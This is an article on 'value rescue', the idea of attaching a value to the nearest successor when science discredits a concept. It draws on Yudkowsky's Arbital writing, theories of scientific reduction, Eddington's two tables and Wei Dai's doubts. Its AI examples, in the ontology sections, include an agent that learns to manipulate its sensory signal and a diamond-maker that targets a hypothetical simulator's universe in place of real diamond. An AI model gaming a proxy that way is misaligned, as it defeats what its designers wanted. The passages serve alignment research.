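# Value Rescue: Carrying a Value Over to the Successor of a Discredited Concept

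## What value rescue is

Value rescue is the proposal that when new knowledge undermines a concept on which the values of a person or other agent depend, the agent should, by default, attach the old value to whatever comes nearest to that concept in the new picture of the world. People care about happiness, fairness or a neighbour's responsibility for what he did, and each of these concepts carries assumptions about what the world contains. Science and philosophy sometimes overturn those assumptions, leaving it unclear what the value applies to. The proposal draws on philosophy of science, decision theory and metaethics, the study of what moral terms mean and what, if anything, they describe. Its main statement is *Rescuing the utility function*, an article by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on Arbital, a reference site for mathematics and AI alignment.

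Yudkowsky explains the proposal with an invented case. Suppose that humanity valued warmth for its own sake. People want the world outside them to be warm, and not only to feel warm themselves, much as a person wants her friends to be happy and wouldn't settle for merely believing they were. Scientists then suggest that heat is disordered kinetic energy, the random motion of particles. When people imagine objects shaking faster and faster, they feel nothing that resembles warmth, so they reject the theory, which scientists later prove.

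People who learn that hot water is made of fast-moving particles might react with horror. They might conclude that the universe contains no heat, only particles that have no temperature of their own, and that the hot feeling is an illusion the particles produce in the nerves. They might find this sad but think it is at least good that everyone now knows.

People who value heat and learn that it consists of moving particles might reason that heat never had to be a basic ingredient of the universe to be worth wanting. The moving particles are the heat, and it is still there in warm water as it always was. But the thought of moving particles stirs no emotion in these people, so they repair their habit of feeling by adopting a rule that whenever they imagine the particles, they will also imagine warmth. This is what Yudkowsky means by a rescue.

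Yudkowsky compares the case with socks. Nobody grieves to learn that a sock is only woven thread, because anyone can see how thread makes up a sock. The link between heat and motion is harder to picture, and the link between minds and brains is harder still. He thinks that difficulty should not affect what a person continues to value.

### The principle and its model

The rule is that when X turns out to be composed of Y, one should by default feel about Y as one felt about X. Yudkowsky allows that other considerations may change the verdict. Because keeping the value is the default, giving it up needs a special reason more than keeping it does.

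The phrase "composed of" covers fewer cases than it seems to. It fits warmth, which consists of particle motion, so every warm thing that the warmth-lovers liked still exists under a more detailed description. Yudkowsky also applies the rule to cases that do not fit this pattern. People once pictured the Sun as a body that circles the Earth, and no such body exists for anything to compose. Yet he argues that the sensible course was to transfer one's feelings about the Sun to the enormous fusion reactor at the centre of the solar system, not to announce that the Sun does not exist. This is a wider rule, under which the value attaches to the nearest thing that does exist. Most of the difficulty in value rescue comes from this widening, because the wider rule depends on a judgement about similarity rather than a fact about composition, and people can disagree about similarity while agreeing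 on all the science.

Yudkowsky offers the rule as a norm. It would be false as a description of human psychology, since people sometimes despair at such discoveries. He adds that the despairing reaction also contains a norm. It moves from "The universe has no basic heat," a description of the universe, to "Therefore nothing in it deserves warm feelings," a norm about how to respond that no experiment in physics could establish. Yudkowsky's case for preferring the rescuing norm to the despairing one ultimately rests on an appeal to intuition.

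The rule is modeled on "saving the phenomena", the old scientific requirement that a new theory still account for what people had already observed. Heliocentric astronomy, for example, explains why the Sun appears to rise and set. Yudkowsky wants a moral counterpart to this requirement. Someone who preferred a warm summer to a cold winter before learning what heat is should still prefer it afterwards.

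Philosophers of science have worked out the requirement in more detail. Hartmann (2002), in *On correspondence*, examines a version due to Heinz Post, the General Correspondence Principle, on which any acceptable new theory should explain the well-confirmed part of its predecessor. In symbols,

S* = T(L | Q)

where S* is the well-confirmed part of the old theory, L is the new theory, Q is a condition that narrows L to the old theory's territory, and T is a translation from the new vocabulary into the old. Special relativity is the typical example: at low velocities its predictions come very close to those of classical mechanics. Post's own favourite was the periodic table, which kept its order when quantum mechanics replaced the physics underneath it.

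Hartmann finds that the historical record does not fit the principle neatly. New theories sometimes lose explanations that the old ones gave, and scientists often cannot tell in advance whether the principle applies to a given pair of theories. Post himself conceded that quantum mechanics does not strictly satisfy the principle, and concluded that quantum mechanics should perhaps not count as the successor of classical mechanics. The failure he conceded is a better reason to distrust the principle, at least in its strict form, than to distrust quantum mechanics.

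The analogy with values has a further weakness. Post protects only the well-confirmed part of a theory, and tests show which part that is. Values have no obvious equivalent of those tests to separate the sound part of an old attitude from the part that rested on a partly mistaken concept's errors. The scientific model therefore lends some support to a presumption of continuity, but gives little help in deciding what should continue.

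### Ontologies, utility functions and crises

An agent's *ontology* is the set of kinds of things and properties in its model of the world. A *utility function* assigns a number to each possible state of the world and so ranks the states by how much the agent wants them. Arbital's *Utility function* gives the example of an agent that assigns 0 to no ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 8 to chocolate. The agent prefers vanilla for certain to an even chance of chocolate or nothing, which has an expected utility of 0.5 × 8 = 4. It would give up the vanilla for a 70 per cent chance of chocolate, which has an expected utility of 5.6. Only the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers matter, so doubling all three would leave every choice the same.

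An agent can behave in line with a utility function without having a table of numbers in its head. Humans do not even behave that way, since psychologists can catch them in inconsistent preferences. Yudkowsky accepts that the idea of a human utility function therefore needs rescuing itself. He would work out reasonably coherent preferences from the inconsistent ones rather than conclude that nobody wants anything.

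A utility function takes its inputs from an ontology, so replacing the ontology can break the function. In one thought experiment, a robot's job is to find and collect spare change around its owner's house. Its world model treats everyday objects as basic items that obey something like high-school physics, with a rudimentary psychology for people and pets, and its utility function ranks the states of that model. A prankster then replaces the model with one based on modern particle physics. The new model is more accurate, and every coin is still where it was. But the utility function requires a list of large objects with shapes and colours, which the new model doesn't supply, so the function returns an error and the robot crashes.

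The robot can no longer find coins in its own picture of the world, though it has not discovered that they are worthless. This is an *ontological crisis*, in which an agent's values are defined in terms that its new model does not contain. De Blanc (2011) named the problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. His example is an agent that aims to keep a region of space at a particular temperature and understands temperature through the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The agent cannot plan until it translates its utility function into the new terms.

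Defining an agent's goals over its own sensory inputs would avoid such crises altogether, since those inputs stay the same whatever model it adopts. De Blanc thinks the drawbacks outweigh this benefit. The designer of an agent wants it to change the world, and a sensory signal is only a proxy for such changes, one that the agent may learn to manipulate. The warmth-lovers would object on similar grounds, because they want a warm world and would not be satisfied by a permanent sensation of warmth in a frozen one.

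A crash may be one of the milder outcomes. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes an agent that wants to make as much diamond as possible but can only consider hypotheses in which the universe is made of classical, indivisible atoms. When it encounters evidence for nuclear physics, its simplest available hypothesis is that a gigantic computer, itself made of classical atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and feeding it the results. The agent then tries to make diamond in the outer universe that would contain this computer. It still follows its original value exactly, but no longer cares about any actual diamond. The commonsense alternative is to decide that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons and carry on. Arbital calls this step "utility rebinding" and reports no known formula for it.

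The usual human example is a believer who loses faith in God. LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, uses this example in its definition of the term. Goals that made sense within the religious worldview come to look obsolete or even meaningless, and the person has to rebuild a set of preferences. This case is milder than the robot's in one respect, because loss of faith removes one kind of being from the person's worldview but leaves people and objects in place. Humans seldom suffer the robot's total failure, probably because they keep their everyday model of the world and use physics only when they need it.

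Two more terms describe what a discovery can do to a concept. *Reduction* means explaining what one theory describes in the terms of another, usually more basic, theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* cites the philosopher J.J.C. Smart, who held that one thing reduces to another only if the first is nothing "over and above" the second. Most reductionists take the reduced thing to be real. If thoughts are brain states, and brain states exist, then thoughts exist. *Elimination* means concluding that the concept refers to nothing real. Medicine eliminated demonic possession, and chemistry eliminated phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off. The horrified warmth-lovers mistook a reduction for an elimination.

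A *successor* is a concept in the new ontology that is a candidate to replace the old concept in an agent's values. Disordered kinetic energy is a successor to warmth, and "nucleus with six protons" is a successor to the diamond-maker's "carbon atom".

### The values at stake

Few people, if any, value warmth in the way the story requires, but Yudkowsky's real examples are more serious. One is moral responsibility, since it is hard to see how anyone can be responsible for an action whose causes go back long before the choice. Another is happiness, which can seem pointless to someone who has just learned that it is neurons firing. A third is rightness, which is in doubt if the universe has no basic property of rightness for moral judgements to detect. Even the modest aim of giving people what they want can be unclear, because experiments reveal circular preferences. If someone prefers A to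 B, B to C and C to A, a person trying to help them has no definite goal.

Responsibility is harder to rescue than happiness. Happiness looks much like heat, in that if it consists of certain patterns of neural activity, then people with those patterns really are happy. Responsibility seems to depend on free will, and Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can define the ordinary notion of free will coherently. If no one can, then no discovery about what free will consists of could provide a successor, and one would have to come from somewhere else.

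In Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, Yudkowsky works out a way to rescue rightness. He starts with six apples on a table. No apple has a tag that reads "6", yet there are six of them. People can miscount them, and a pill that changed someone's count would not change the number of apples. The number is the output of a function, counting, that takes the state of the table as its input. He suggests that rightness is the output of a vastly more complicated function, which corresponds to what a person would decide with more knowledge, more time to weigh arguments and a better understanding of herself. On this account, people can still be mistaken about what is right, and a pill that made murder seem right to someone would not make it right.

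Yudkowsky gives up the common intuition that a valid moral argument ought to be able to persuade anyone. His counterexample is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It could follow every step of a moral argument without error and go on making paperclips. A philosopher who thought universal persuasiveness essential to morality would say that Yudkowsky had replaced rightness with something else, and the principle of value rescue does not by itself determine who is correct.

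The principle leaves three questions open. The first is how an agent should judge which successor is nearest. A diamond-maker that has learned about neutrons must decide whether carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but is heavier, still counts as carbon. Arbital compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee counts as a person. Either question might stay unsettled even if everyone agreed on every physical and biological fact. The second is what the agent should do when even the nearest candidate is a poor match, or when there is no candidate. The third is what a completed rescue guarantees. An agent that had settled on the wrong successor would by then care about that successor, and might have no sense of loss to warn it.

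## Finding out what the discovery did to the concept

The horrified warmth-lovers mistook a discovery that warmth has parts for a discovery that it doesn't exist. To rescue a value, we first have to work out which kind of discovery was made, because a value needs far less repair if its object turned out to have parts than if its object never existed.

Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that ontological crises are several problems that differ in difficulty and need different methods, though writers have tended to treat them as one. Some changes affect only how detailed a model is, as when physicists replaced the indivisible atom with smaller particles. In other cases the goal has no object at all. Pärnpuu's example is the goal of finding a sister one doesn't have.

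A discovery can show that a thing is not fundamental, that it is not as people described it, or that it does not exist. Socks, for example, are not fundamental, but learning this does not overturn people's ordinary beliefs about them.

Simultaneity is not as people described it. In Newton's physics, whether two events happen at the same moment is the same for everyone, but in Einstein's special theory of relativity it depends on how the observer is moving. Suppose two friends care about raising a glass at the same instant. They live on space stations that are at rest relative to each other and 225 million kilometres apart, roughly the average distance from Earth to Mars. They synchronise their clocks and drink at an agreed time. A traveller passing along the line between them at 30 kilometres a second would find the two toasts out of step by less than a tenth of a second. If the stations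 were a thousand light years apart, the same traveller would find a gap of about five weeks. The friends drank at the same moment by their own clocks, but there is no further fact, the same for every observer, about whether the toasts were simultaneous.

Phlogiston does not exist. Chemists thought that burning released it, and that metals had their metallic character, which ash lacks, because they contained it. Lavoisier argued that burning bodies take in oxygen instead, and nothing in his chemistry does what phlogiston was supposed to do. Witches do not exist either. The people whom courts condemned for witchcraft were real, but none of them had the powers they were accused of having.

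Phlogiston also illustrates why being unreal differs from being non-fundamental. It does not exist, even though its believers thought it was an elementary substance, and so more basic than things that do exist, such as socks.

### Telling reduction from elimination

Ernest Nagel gave the account of theory reduction that later philosophers of science start from. On his view, a theory reduces to a more basic one when its laws follow logically from the basic theory's laws, usually with the help of *bridge laws*, which connect the two theories' vocabularies.

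The philosophers Churchland and Churchland, in *Intertheoretic Reduction*, use temperature as an example. Treat a gas as a swarm of tiny bodies that obey Newton's laws and bounce off the walls of their container. The pressure P and volume V then satisfy

PV = (2n/3) × (mv²/2)

where n is the number of molecules and mv²/2 is the average kinetic energy of one molecule. Scientists already had a law for gases that did not mention molecules:

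PV = μRT

Here μ is the amount of gas in moles, R is a constant and T is the temperature. The two laws agree if

T = mv²/3k

where k is another constant, Boltzmann's. This last equation is the bridge law. Particle mechanics has no word for temperature, and the bridge law supplies the link that lets a physicist derive the old law from the new theory.

Nagel's account has trouble with the fact that most old theories are at least slightly false. Real gases do not quite obey the gas law, and planets do not quite move in Kepler's ellipses. A valid derivation of a false theory must have at least one false premise. Often this is harmless. Newton could derive Kepler's laws by assuming that a planet's mass is negligible beside the Sun's, which is nearly true. Nagel expected a good reduction to correct the older theory. But no small correction helps when the old theory's objects do not exist. Scientists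 once identified heat with a fluid called caloric. There is no such fluid, so no true bridge law can equate its pressure with anything.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kenneth Schaffner's solution is that in such cases scientists derive a corrected version of the old theory, not the original. Paul Churchland (1985) develops a similar idea in *Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States*. From the new theory, plus some simplifying assumptions, one derives an "image" of the old theory in the new theory's vocabulary. One then pairs each term in the image with an old term, to record that the new term applies wherever people used to apply the old one. Even a badly false theory can have an image, because the pairing does not imply that the old term ever named anything.

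For Churchland, the claim that temperature *is* mean molecular kinetic energy comes last. What justifies it is the smoothness of the reduction. A reduction is smooth if the simplifying assumptions are not wildly false and most of the old principles have close counterparts in the image. The result is a scale:

- At one end, the old objects survive under a new description. Temperature belongs here, and so does light, which is electromagnetic waves.
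- In the middle, they survive only in a significantly altered form. Newton treated mass and length as properties that a body has by itself, whereas in relativity a body has them only relative to a frame of reference.
- At the far end, the new theory has nothing from which to reconstruct the old objects, and scientists drop them. Churchland and Churchland place phlogiston, caloric, the four humours and the vital spirit here.

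A theory's place on the scale doesn't settle what happened to each of its concepts, so an agent has to classify them one at a time. Churchland holds that a theory of heat committed to caloric, a fluid that does not exist, has a "moderately impressive" reduction to modern physics. Believers in caloric had got a good deal right about how heat behaves. The same discovery therefore explained temperature and eliminated caloric, and someone who had valued warmth would need a different verdict from someone who had valued the fluid.

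*Collapse of the New Wave*, a critique of this family of accounts, quotes Churchland's remark that reduction "may be smooth, or bumpy, or anywhere in between". Ronald Endicott objects that this scale conflates reduction, which keeps the old objects, with replacement, which does not. The objection has some force here, because smoothness comes in degrees and the scale sets no threshold at which a thing counts as real. Two physicists could agree on every pairing between Newton's terms and Einstein's and still disagree about whether Newtonian mass exists. Part of that dispute is about whether the old word still refers to anything.

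Smoothness has a more serious limit for someone trying to rescue a value. It measures how well the new theory matches the old one's predictions and explanations, but a value may depend on something that contributes little to either. Over short distances and at low speeds, relativity reproduces almost everything Newton's physics predicts about the friends' toast. The friends have lost nothing if they only wanted to drink together by their own clocks, but if they wanted the moment to be the same for the whole universe, what they wanted does not exist, however smooth the reduction. The agent has to know which part of the concept its value depended on, and it cannot learn this from physics.

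### Eddington's two tables

The astronomer Arthur Eddington opened *The nature of the physical world* (1928) with a case that is harder to classify than it looks. He said he had sat down to write at two tables. The familiar table is coloured, fairly permanent and above all "substantial". The scientific table is mostly empty space, with electric charges rushing about in it whose combined bulk is less than a billionth of the table's. Elsewhere in the book he compared stepping on a plank to stepping on a swarm of flies.

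Has physics shown that the table is not solid, or has it shown what solidity is? The philosopher Susan Stebbing attacked Eddington's treatment of this question in *Philosophy and the Physicists* (1937). She thought it absurd to ask how the familiar table is related to the scientific one, because the question assumes that there are two tables. As *The Philosopher Versus the Physicist* recounts, she also complained that Eddington could not decide which was real, sometimes treating the familiar table as an illusion and sometimes treating the scientific one as a shadow.

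Her reply on solidity is more precise. Janssen-Lauret (2023), in *Susan Stebbing on Well-Foundedness*, explains that Stebbing accused Eddington of assuming that a solid object must have solid parts. In her view, physicists had given up the belief that the table consists of "solid atomic balls", but their discovery left the table as solid as before.

This is right if "solid" means what people usually need it to mean, that a table keeps its shape and an elbow does not sink into it. Physicists can explain both facts by the behaviour of electrons and atomic nuclei, so in this sense they have found out what solidity is. But Eddington had anticipated this reply. He wrote that by "substantial" he meant not merely that the table holds up when he leans on it, but that it consists of "substance", a stuff with some nature of its own. He found nothing of the kind in the scientific table. So he had some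 reason to think that physics had removed something from his picture of the table, though Stebbing was right that it had not removed the table itself. People who value solid furniture can carry on as before, unless they valued it for its continuous inner substance, in which case they have a harder problem.

Eddington answered Stebbing in a talk at Cambridge in November 1938. He said that physicists are concerned with ordinary chairs, because London's transport authority had consulted them about improving its bus seats. This is a good point, but it supports Stebbing's side better than his own, because the physicists could help only if the seats in their calculations were the seats that passengers sat on. By then Eddington was writing of two "stories" instead of two worlds. This is close to Churchland and Churchland's view of reduction as a relation between two ways of describing one set of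 things.

He still would not say that the familiar story was just a less accurate version of the scientific one. He told the meeting that we know of consciousness but physics does not represent it. If he was right, the table is a poor guide to happiness, one of the values people most want to rescue.

### Does having parts make a thing unreal?

The reasoning that leads from physics to the loss of the table is short:

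1. The table consists of particles.
2. No particle is solid.
3. Therefore there is no solid table.

Both premises are true or nearly true, but the conclusion does not follow from them. It would follow if a whole could have a property only when its parts have it, but that is false. A gas has a temperature although no single molecule does, and a council can pass a motion although none of its members can pass one alone.

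The other way is to add the premise that only basic things are real. This makes the argument valid and the second premise unnecessary, since having parts would be enough to rule the table out. But atoms and protons also have parts, so anyone who accepts the added premise must give up much of the physics that started the worry. The added premise also undermines the first premise, because a table that does not exist cannot consist of anything.

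A defender can avoid that last problem by saying that there are only particles arranged in the shape of a table, and no table in addition to them. But most people who believe in tables never thought that a table was something in addition to its materials. The reworded view predicts exactly the same experiences as theirs, and it gives nobody a new reason to stop caring about furniture.

Stebbing's work raises a further difficulty for the idea that only basic things are real. She held that logic alone cannot establish that reality has a basic level, and that if there is one, people have to discover it. If matter turns out to have ever smaller parts without end, the idea would imply that nothing material is real, including the particles that were meant to replace the table. A weaker claim is more plausible, and one can accept it and still believe in tables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's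 *Intertheory Relations in Physics* notes that some philosophers take a more fundamental theory to have an ontology that is at least closer to the truth.

Someone might grant that tables and warm rooms exist but insist that only basic things can be *valuable*. Arbital lists this as one of the claims a person may be making by saying "There is really no such thing as heat!" This is a claim about what people should value, so physics cannot establish it, and there is little other reason to accept it. People have always known that their friends have bones and organs without loving them less.

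There are exceptions. An old argument for immortality held that the soul has no parts and therefore cannot break apart. A person who valued the soul because it would last forever would have good reason to be troubled by evidence that the mind depends on a brain with many parts. The missing premise is true of this concept, because the believer derived the soul's permanence from its having no parts. The right conclusion is then that the soul is not as described or does not exist, and the argument from parts legitimately supports it.

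### How a wrong classification shows itself

Someone who panics over a mere reduction usually denies that a thing exists while relying on it as much as ever. For example, a person who values warmth but calls heat an illusion still tests the bathwater before getting in. One check is to apply the same reasoning to something whose parts are easy to see, such as a sock. If the reasoning would also prove that socks don't exist, it is faulty.

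Much of the panic comes from a failure of imagination, as it did for the warmth-lovers. Churchland answers a more careful version of their reasoning, that nobody can deduce from the mechanics of molecules that a fire will be warm. He agrees that nobody can, but for the trivial reason that the word "warm" does not occur in the mechanics of molecules, and no theory yields informative conclusions in words it does not contain. If reduction required such a deduction, even temperature would be irreducible. Churchland and Churchland add that before Maxwell nobody would have expected a theory about charged pith balls and compass needles to explain light. These examples don't prove that neuroscientists will explain happiness in the same way, but they do show that finding an explanation hard to picture is weak evidence against it.

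The opposite error is to force a match for something that doesn't exist. An Arbital page describes a person who believed that caloric was what made heat good, and who looks for the nearest thing to caloric after physicists have abandoned it. Electricity is a candidate because it flows, and the equation for current through a wire has the same form as the equation for heat through a metal bar. But electric current doesn't make a summer's day warm. The philosopher of science C. Ulises Moulines, criticising a related account of reduction, warned that two theories can share a mathematical structure by chance while dealing with entirely different things. A forced match can be recognised when the candidate resembles the old concept in its mathematics but plays none of its role.

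Matching phlogiston with oxygen fails in another way. Both play a part in burning, but phlogiston leaves the burning body and oxygen enters it, so the match would reverse the old theory's central claim. Forced matches can also do harm. A community that wanted to punish witches might stop believing in them and transfer its hostility to whoever most resembled one. It would do better to recognise first that nothing suitable remains, and then treat what to do about that as a separate problem.

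People can also classify a discovery's effect too early. In the nineteenth century, the known mechanical and chemical sources of energy could have kept a star shining for no more than a few tens of millions of years, but geologists had evidence of a far longer history of the Earth. Lord Kelvin was ready to declare the stars young, but they were old, and physicists had not yet discovered their nuclear energy source. Physicists also tried for decades to explain electromagnetism by the mechanics of an invisible medium, the aether. They never succeeded, and relativity did away with the aether while electromagnetism remained as a basic theory. A failed reduction can mean that the thing does not exist, but it can also mean that the proposed explanation is incomplete or that the thing needs no deeper one.

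This matters most for concepts that people's values depend on. Churchland and Churchland think that neuroscientists may eventually discard "beliefs" and "the will", but that future research must decide this. Someone who values responsibility and thinks it requires a will therefore cannot yet tell from the science whether the concept of a will is going to be discarded. A provisional classification is still useful, as long as the person remembers that it is provisional and does not give up a value because of a forecast.

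## Deciding whether to rescue the value at all

A person can classify a discovery correctly and still not know how to respond to it. Suppose one of the warmth-lovers accepts that heat is molecular motion and that hot water really is hot. She may still wonder whether anything so mechanical deserves the devotion she used to give warmth. Learning more physics will not help her decide, because she already accepts the physics.

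Yudkowsky's article on Arbital contains an argument for people in her position. In steps, it runs:

1. When someone who accepts the physics says "There is no such thing as heat," she is partly giving a verdict on what people ought to value.
2. A person whose feelings about warmth clash with her new knowledge can settle into not caring about warmth, or into caring about molecular motion as she used to care about warmth.
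3. Both end states are stable, so a wish for consistency cannot tell her which to choose.
4. To someone still undecided, caring about the motion is the more appealing of the two.
5. So, by default, she should rescue the value.

### Three agents

The claim about hidden verdicts is right for heat. Someone who says that heat does not exist but agrees that the bathwater is at 40 degrees is not disputing anything about the bathwater. But the claim depends on classifying the discovery correctly, since "There is no such thing as phlogiston" is simply a true description. The claim also does not by itself support rescue, because "molecular motion deserves what warmth deserved" is a verdict too.

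Yudkowsky then compares three agents, called here the undecided agent, the indifferent agent and the rescuer. The first knows that it is confused and wants to resolve the tension. The second has erased all its feelings about warmth, as if it had never had them. The third feels about molecular motion what people used to feel about warmth.

The indifferent agent and the rescuer are both *reflectively consistent*, meaning neither wants its own values to be different. Suppose the indifferent agent spends all ten of its free hours each week on music. If it came to love warmth as well, it might spend four of those hours chopping firewood. A warm house is worth nothing by its present values, so it sees this change only as a loss of four hours of music. If the rescuer stopped loving warmth, it would gain four hours of music but have a cold house, which by its present values is a bad trade.

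There are more options than these two agents suggest, because "caring about molecular motion" can mean several things. A cold lake holds far more thermal energy than a cup of hot tea because it is so much larger. An agent that rescued warmth as total energy would prefer the lake, one that rescued it as temperature would prefer the tea, and both would be stable. Anyone who acts on Yudkowsky's argument has to adopt a particular rescue, which may appeal to her less than the general idea did.

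Humans cannot fully become either the indifferent agent or the rescuer, because they cannot rewrite their own feelings. A woman who decides that warmth is worthless will keep enjoying the fire. Yudkowsky thinks this is perhaps lucky, since she may still reconsider. A machine that could edit its own values might be unable to reverse such a decision.

### Why rescue might seem more appealing

Yudkowsky's main appeal to the undecided is that it isn't especially sensible to end up valuing nothing at all. This is a fair appeal even to someone who has only stopped caring about warmth, though it may sound exaggerated to her because she may still love music. If warmth is worthless because it has parts, then so are music and her friends. The appeal is much weaker when the discredited concept turns out to refer to nothing. A chemist who stopped caring about phlogiston because it didn't exist had no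 reason to doubt his other interests.

He also thinks it would be strange to demand that the lowest level of the universe match people's innate picture of it. Anyone who demanded this would be disappointed in almost any universe. That is a good reason to distrust the demand, but it doesn't show that every disappointed wish deserves a substitute. People who hoped to live forever also wanted a lot, and they may simply not get it.

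Another test is to ask what a person would think if she had always known the truth and had never been taught to find it alarming. A child who learned early on that heat is motion would presumably still prefer warm summers. The test is useful partly because it can also count against a rescue, since a child who has never heard of phlogiston does not miss it. But upbringing can make almost anything feel natural, so the calmest response may not be the right one.

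People may also have good reasons to avoid a question even when those reasons are not evidence about its answer. In *Don't Stop Believing (Hold onto That Warm Fuzzy Feeling)*, Elliott and Isserow conclude that, given what most people want, an ordinary person probably should not choose to learn the truth about moral nihilism, roughly the view that nothing is really right or wrong. This possibility does not threaten the rescue of warmth, because the rescuer and the indifferent agent believe the same physics. It matters more for rightness, where people still dispute whether there is anything to rescue.

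None of these considerations would persuade an agent that was already indifferent, but that is not a serious defect. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that people who gave up every conclusion they could not prove to a sceptic's satisfaction would have almost no beliefs left. By the same standard, the rescuer's refusal to change its mind is not an argument against indifference.

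### Is the argument circular?

The conclusion that a person *should* rescue her values uses a concept that may itself need rescuing. Many people feel that "should" refers to a basic property of rightness. If the universe has no such property, "should" has the same problem as "warmth", and an opponent can object that Yudkowsky relies on a concept that only his own proposal could repair.

Yudkowsky replies that the argument starts from the ordinary, unrepaired sense of "should". A hunter-gatherer who has never discussed metaethics can wonder what he should do without any theory about the basic ingredients of the universe. A modern person who is confused about the word can likewise find one course more sensible than another. If she then rescues "should", she can use the repaired concept to judge that rescuing it was better than giving it up. Yudkowsky admits that someone could call this circular,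 but says they could equally call it self-consistent.

His essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* explains why he tolerates some loops. Suppose a sheet of paper carries two sentences, one saying that everything on the sheet is true and the other that a helium atom weighs 20 grams. Nothing connects the sheet to actual helium, so its claim to be true is worthless as evidence. A person who uses her brain to ask whether brains are reliable also reasons in a loop, but she can find evidence along the way. For example, natural selection would have eliminated brains that were hopeless at prediction. In *My Kind of Reflection* he concedes that he has not yet formalised the difference.

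Self-consistency is some evidence for a position, because some positions lack it. For example, one rule says that nobody should use a concept absent from basic physics. "Should" is itself absent from basic physics, so anyone who obeys the rule has to stop stating it. Despair has the same problem when it becomes a general doctrine, but rescue does not. *Circular Reasoning*, an online essay on such disputes, even counts a valid circular argument as slight evidence for its conclusion.

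The indifferent agent avoids the problem because it can simply not value warmth, without having to hold that nobody should. A more troubling rival would have a complete set of normative concepts of its own. In *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, Eklund (2026) imagines a community that uses "ought\*" where English speakers use "ought". The starred word guides its users' actions in the same way but applies to different acts. English speakers can truly say that they ought to do what they ought to do, but the others can just as truly say that they ought\* to do what they ought\* to do. Likewise, if English speakers point to their reasons, the others can point to their reasons\*.

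A rescued "should" that endorses itself is not self-defeating, but this doesn't show that it is better than a rival that also endorses itself. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about beliefs in *My Kind of Reflection*. If someone draws a map of a city from fantasy and copies it four times, all five maps will agree and none will be accurate. A walk through the city would expose that mistake, but people who use "ought\*" need not have any false beliefs about the city, so a walk wouldn't show them that they were wrong.

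How much this matters depends on what one wants from the argument. Eklund raises the problem for "ardent realists", who think that reality itself favours some actions over others. On Lau's (2022) summary, they must either favour their own concepts through illicitly circular reasoning or change the subject. Yudkowsky can accept the symmetry because he has already given up the idea that moral truths must persuade every mind. But his argument is then advice to people who share certain intuitions, and it cannot show that someone who ends up indifferent has made a mistake.

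### The possibility that no rescue is acceptable

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that an acceptable rescue is available. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy on LessWrong, doubts that this is safe to assume. In *Beware Selective Nihilism*, Dai (2012) complains that the site's readers dismiss nihilism too quickly, although Dai is far from certain that it is correct.

Dai's reasoning, given in an earlier post, is that many people dislike moral arbitrariness, so they will accept a translation of their values into the new ontology only if some principle supports it. But their everyday model of the world evolved from whatever worked, and there may be no principled way to translate it. In that case no translation would be acceptable to them, and despair is a legitimate response. Humans had no kind or farsighted designer, so Dai sees no guarantee that they can do much better than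 the coin-collecting robot.

In the everyday model, each person is in a certain amount of pain. A model that lists only particles, with their positions and velocities, doesn't list pain. To translate the wish for less pain into the particle model, someone would need a rule that picks out which patterns of particles are pain and measures how bad each one is. Two rules could agree about every adult human and disagree about fish, and the original wish might give no reason to prefer either.

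The warmth example hides this difficulty because physicists have an equation that connects temperature to the energy of molecules, while nobody has a comparable equation for pain. An undecided person might find rescue more appealing than indifference in the abstract, yet reject every specific proposal for it.

Yet with fish, too many rules fit, rather than none. People often accept an arbitrary choice within limits. Many countries set the voting age at 18, and people can accept that the exact number is arbitrary without concluding that adults and infants are alike. Only someone who rejects every rule that is at all arbitrary is left with no solution. It is unclear why she should reject them all, since her dislike of arbitrariness is one value among many and may itself need rescuing.

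This reply works best when little depends on the choice. Setting the voting age a year too high does limited harm, but the choice between two rules for pain could determine whether the suffering of billions of fish counts at all. Dai's worry could therefore still be justified, but it is too early to despair because nobody has shown that a principled translation is impossible.

### Selective nihilism

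Dai separately warns about *selective nihilism*, in which people who reject nihilism in general discard some values as unreal while keeping others that are open to the same objection. Dai's example is Yudkowsky's *Timeless Identity* (2008), an essay on what makes someone the same person over time.

The essay discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A machine on Earth records the exact state of a traveller's cells and destroys her body, and a machine on Mars builds an exact replica out of new matter. Many people feel that the traveller has died and been replaced by a copy. Yudkowsky replies that in quantum mechanics there is no fact about which electron is which, so it makes no sense to ask whether the body on Mars has the "same" atoms. He guesses that a person continues through the pattern of connections in her brain and the way her earlier states cause her later ones.

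Dai thinks people value both physical and psychological continuity. A typical person would not want to step into the machine, and she would also refuse a gradual physical change that turned her into someone with a very different mind. If she should stop caring about physical continuity because it does not exist in fundamental physics, she should stop caring about pain and happiness too. In ordinary life, people agree about which object today is a continuation of which object yesterday, just as they agree about what counts as pain. They disagree about exotic cases of both, and their criteria for both probably have no simple physical definition.

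In the comments on the post, Tyrrell McAllister objected that what matters is whether a concept *reduces* to fundamental physics, not whether it appears there. Pain may well reduce to something, whereas the identity of individual particles does not, so a person could consistently keep one and drop the other. This is the right criterion, but Dai had a good answer. Yudkowsky had shown only that one account of physical continuity makes no sense. For example, a person might care that her body follows an unbroken path through space, and the machine on Mars breaks that path even if electrons have no individual identity.

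Yudkowsky replied that he had never stopped caring about continuity, and had only moved his concern to causal continuity or continuity of pattern after the version based on particles turned out to be nonsense. By this description, he rescued the value. The same change can therefore look like a rescue to someone who thinks people value one kind of continuity, and like a loss to someone who thinks they value several.

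There is some evidence that physical continuity matters to people in its own right. Carl Shulman defended this view against another commenter, who doubted it because the writers of the original *Star Trek* seemed to see no problem with including teleportation. Shulman replied that the teleporter looks like instantaneous movement on screen, and thought viewers would react very differently if it slowly burned the traveller to ashes and then grew a copy of her in a vat.

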